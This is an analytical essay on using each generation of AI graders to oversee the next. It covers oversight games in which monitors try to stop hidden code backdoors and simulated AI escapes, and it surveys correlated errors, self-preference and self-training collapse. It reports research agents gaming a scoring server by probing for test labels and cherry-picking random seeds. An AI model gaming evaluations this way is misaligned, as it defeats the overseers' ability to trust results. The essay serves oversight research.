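The argument works by induction. Specialists test a grader on work they can judge and find that they can trust the grader. The laboratory then uses it to train an agent slightly more capable than the grader's own models. If the grader is good enough for that small step, the agent learns to do good work. If the agent can also judge other agents' work well, it can become the next grader. People then have to check only the first grader themselves.

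The starting grader is the best-supported part of this method, because specialists can measure its errors directly. The laboratory can also partly control the size of each step by replacing the grader partway through training instead of waiting for the finished agent. But a new base model may be far more capable than the last one even before it has trained on any reports.

It is less clear that a grader can handle even a small step up in capability. In the original weak-to-strong experiment, results were poor on the only grading task.

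The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the successor is fit to grade. Its training rewarded it for writing reports, not for judging them. If it learned to leave out failed experiments because the old grader missed the omission, nothing in that training taught it to object when another agent does the same. A proof by induction also needs each step to preserve a property exactly, but fitness to grade is a matter of degree, so small losses can add up over generations.

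Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, and one unsound step spoils everything after it. The chance that ten steps are all sound is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 90%, each step would need a 99% chance. If whatever spoils one step would spoil them all, the chance could be as high as 95%, but no later grader would catch the failure.

Fresh checks from outside the chain help a great deal. Suppose specialists test each new grader and catch 80% of the unsound ones without rejecting any sound ones, and the laboratory repeats the step whenever they catch one. A grader that passes is then sound with probability

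0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 0.99.

| Outside check after each step | Chance that ten steps are all sound |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Catches 50% of unsound graders | 77% |
| Catches 80% of unsound graders | 90% |
| Catches 80% for five steps, then none | 73% |

These checks have to use evidence that the chain didn't produce, such as specialists' verdicts, planted errors or the results of unpublished research. Verdicts from a second grader built from the same generation of models would not count.

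### Oversight across a widening gap

The 95% is only an illustration. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such probabilities from games in which one language model oversees another that is trying to defeat it. Up to 14 models played both roles in each game.

Engels and colleagues rated the models with the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

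1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Each model had one rating as overseer and another as opponent. Engels and colleagues plotted both against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They expected each curve to be flat while models are too weak to play, rise in a straight line, and flatten again once better play is impossible. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game. For the main games, they fitted straight lines unless the data justified a flat part.

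| Game | The overseer's task | What happens as models improve | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy through discussion | Both sides get better, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after three rounds | Judges get better, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | Attackers get better much faster than reviewers | 10.0% |
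| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Monitors get better, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the working backdoors were no harder to detect.

These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. Suppose skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability, and the overseer has an advantage of a points over an equally capable opponent. Splitting a gap of D points into n equal steps then succeeds with probability

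[1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400)]^(−n).

With a gap of 400 and an advantage of 400, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, three steps 56% and ten steps 31%. Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer, but every extra step adds another chance to fail. With no advantage, one step is best, succeeding 9% of the time, compared with 6% for two steps.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps. Success generally fell as the gap widened, regardless of the number of steps.

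The percentages are poor forecasts for current models, which have overtaken those in the study. The studied models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines. The opponents deceived because they were instructed to. The games test whether an overseer can catch an opponent, but nobody trained a model on the overseers' verdicts, so it remains untested whether catching an opponent would produce a trustworthy successor.

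The method is more useful than the numbers because the laboratory could repeat it with each generation of its models, having them hide faults in research reports and look for hidden faults. If the models improve faster at hiding faults than at finding them, using each generation to grade the next will become less reliable over time, however well it works now.

### Models that grade themselves

When a model grades its own work, there is no capability gap between the grader and the model being graded, but nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes. In one method, majority voting, the model attempts a problem several times and is rewarded for the attempts that match its most common answer. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15, training favours 12, whether or not it is right. This can help at first, because the most common answer is often better than a single attempt. But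 training also makes the attempts more alike, and a model can reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares majority voting with two rewards for confidence in training small models on mathematics problems. Performance rapidly collapsed with all three, while models trained on correct answers kept improving. When the reward was the model's own certainty, its score fell from 68.4 before the collapse to 2.8 after it on one mathematics test, and from 48.8 to 29.7 on a test of mixed tasks. Lin (2026) recounts in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* that other researchers have seen models learn to ignore the question and repeat a fixed answer.

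Such collapses can also happen without self-grading. Lin trained a model on programming problems, using a program to check whether its code worked. In one run, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin also ran chains of ten short rounds of training, with each round starting from the model produced by the last. The final model solved 20.7% of problems when the training method compared attempts at the same problem, as the laboratory's does, and 11.8% with a simpler method. Even with these comparisons, the model lost about 17 points between its peak and the end of each round. A chain can therefore fail even when every score is correct, so the laboratory needs to check the agent during each round as well as after it. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes similar declines in other kinds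 of self-training and notes that nobody has a unified explanation.

A grader that starts as a copy of the model being trained does somewhat better than a model rewarding its own confidence, because the grader reads the work. In Ye and Benton's experiments, such a grader recovered less than half of the possible gain before over-optimisation set in, and recovering the rest required new verdicts from a stronger model. Even DeepSeekMath-V2, which eventually stopped using human labels, began with a verifier trained on mathematicians' scores.

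### Mistakes that related models share

A grader from the previous generation is less independent than it seems, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a statistic similar to kappa that counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they match.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between resemblance and score. More accurate models also tend to resemble the judges more, but after the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's,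 although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model only 41%.

Similarity also limits what one model can teach another, because a supervisor is less able to correct mistakes that it makes too. In 12 pairs of weak supervisors and strong students, the students gained more on tasks where the two models made different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and also that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. If the trend continues, later graders in the chain will be less independent of the agents they grade than earlier ones were.

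*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how independent the judges on a mixed panel are. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Measured against the majority verdict of 100 people, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated graders, nine such judges are equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 2.6.

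The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and a minority reading of an ambiguous sentence isn't always a mistake, so the judges may be better than these figures suggest. But research reports are often ambiguous too.

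### Preferring one's own work

Models also tend to favour their own answers. This bias is hard to measure, because a judge's own answer may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have been responding mainly to the answers themselves.

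Self-preference varies by model and subject. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) finds it in five of six judges. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which in earlier research strongly favoured its own programming answers but was biased against its own medical ones. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in models that judge answers about images, and finds that Qwen models often favour one another. But a large Qwen judge in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were. Rubrics don't reliably prevent the bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that found same-family preference in rubric-based grading.

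In training, a flat bonus for every report by a related agent cancels out. The harm comes when the grader gives the highest score to whichever attempt is most like what it would have written, because training then makes the agent more like the grader, including in its mistakes, and the next grader inherits them. A flat bonus does matter when the laboratory uses the grader to choose between agents from different families, or to decide whether a report is good enough to act on.

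### Where to find independent graders

Models from other developers are the easiest to obtain. At the average correlation that Kohli measured, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, five to 1.95 and nine to 2.18, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. The laboratory should choose judges that rarely make the same mistakes as each other on its own reports, because models from different companies can still make the same errors.

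A grader trained on different data from the agent might have different blind spots, but training a capable model from scratch would be very expensive. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing only the model's architecture may not be enough. A cheaper option is to reserve some data for the grader. For example, developers could train only the grader on specialists' critiques, which would give it at least one source of knowledge that the agent lacks.

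An older model has a longer record, and Redwood Research thinks that less capable models are less likely to scheme. But an old grader falls further behind with every generation. If each generation gains 100 Elo points, a grader that the laboratory keeps for four generations will be 400 points behind, the gap at which Engels and colleagues' estimates are so low. The old model is more useful as a second opinion. When it disagrees with the new grader about a report that specialists can understand, the specialists can find out which grader is right and whether the standard has drifted.

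Human verdicts remain the most independent check, although people share blind spots with one another and with the text that models learn from. AI judges can replace only some of these verdicts. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. A laboratory that would need 400 expert verdicts to evaluate a new agent would still need at least 200 if it also used the previous generation as a judge.

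Scarce specialists are therefore best used when a new grader replaces the old one. Estimating to within five percentage points how many of the passed reports are good takes about 1,300 hours of their time. The laboratory couldn't spare that many hours every week, but it could once or twice a year.

### AI agents that improve the method

AI agents may also be able to find better ways for weak graders to train strong models. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 this problem, with a very small Qwen model as the weak supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter one as the strong student. The student had to learn which of two chat replies people preferred. Each agent had its own sandbox for experiments, and they shared findings and code. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

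The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. The agents took five days and 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they worked many more hours and could keep submitting until something scored well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was essentially a validation set, meaning data used to guide the choice of method.

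Giving each agent a different starting direction helped a great deal. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, which suggests that copies of one model share research habits as well as mistakes. Anthropic reports that even these agents reached almost three times the human score.

Results on new data are better evidence than the 0.97. Wen and colleagues applied the best method to checking mathematics, where it had a PGR of 0.94, and to checking code, where its PGR of 0.47 was about double the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

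Using one of the agents' ideas to train Claude Sonnet 4 raised the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, it had a PGR of 0.78. The production trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

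- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and ignored the weak supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked.
- Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- Agents worked out correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

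Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train models to evaluate fuzzier research, which would make the least certain steps in the chain more reliable. But these agents could make progress only because the server had correct answers to score them against. For fuzzy research, the lab would already need to know which evaluations were right, at least for a sample.

### When people lose track of the work

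Specialists can check a new grader only if they understand the work it grades. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects signs that this understanding is already declining. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher said that staff had to ask one copy of a model to read what another had written, though people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line.

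These are anecdotes and indirect measures, but they suggest that there could be too much work for humans to check long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. In the ten-step example, losing the outside check halfway through lowers the chance of a sound chain from 90% to 73%.

Redwood Research expects online training on human feedback to end once people hand over the work entirely. It hopes that the AI systems will by then be good enough to take over improving their successors, a condition it calls the "Basin of Good Deference". Systems in the basin can be imperfectly aligned and imperfectly wise, as long as they are good enough to make the next generation more aligned, wiser and more competent at managing risks, so that errors shrink from one generation to the next.

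If every handover carries a 5% risk of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding failure falls to 50% after about 13.5 handovers, or just under seven years at two a year. If the risk starts at 5% but halves with each handover, the chance of avoiding failure never drops below 90%. If it instead doubles each time, the chance is only 8% after five handovers.

Redwood Research thinks that, with a good starting point, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over less careful rivals. This estimate assumes that the first systems aren't scheming, which it treats as a separate problem. Redwood Research also says it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to enter and whether it exists, though the author is fairly confident that something like it does.

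Making the next handover go well is also a hard-to-check task, so people may be unable to tell whether the systems are doing it well. The systems themselves may not know how much effort it needs. Keeping successors trustworthy could take far more work than making them capable, and competition might not leave time for it. If a system shares a fault with its successor and doesn't recognise it as a fault, it can't deliberately correct it. More copies of the same system would not help, and more capable systems may not either if their mistakes keep becoming more alike.

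Redwood Research proposes handing work over to AI systems gradually, with people keeping the tasks that the systems do worst. It would also run long trials first. If the systems were going to work alone for five months, a one-month trial would mean extrapolating to a period only five times as long. But people would still have to find the time to judge the trial's results.

### Auditing the people

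Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to detect when people no longer understand what they are approving. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or development work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer the questions. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes, and they get too little notice to learn the work from scratch.

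At least one person has to understand each important aspect of the work. The audit requires a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that led to it, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field generally knows.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release, even for internal use, of any system that depends on the work until the contributors can show they understand it. After repeated failures, the team's authority to release systems would be suspended and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. To encourage honest answers, failing an audit wouldn't affect anyone's performance review.

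Auditors can sample. If a share f of the work would fail, n random audits will find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding an example. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Relatively few audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but finding an isolated gap takes many more. The auditors also need to be as expert as the people they question and to have months of access to the company's code and records.

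The proposal is untested. People can also understand a piece of work thoroughly and still be wrong about it. An audit of the flattery project might establish that the researchers know how the test works without revealing that it measures politeness. An audit also can't make a new grader more accurate. It does give the laboratory a reason to stop the chain while people can still check the next step. If nobody at the laboratory can explain how the new grader was tested or why its scores differ from the old one's, the grader fails the audit, and the laboratory can't use it to train the next agent until somebody can.
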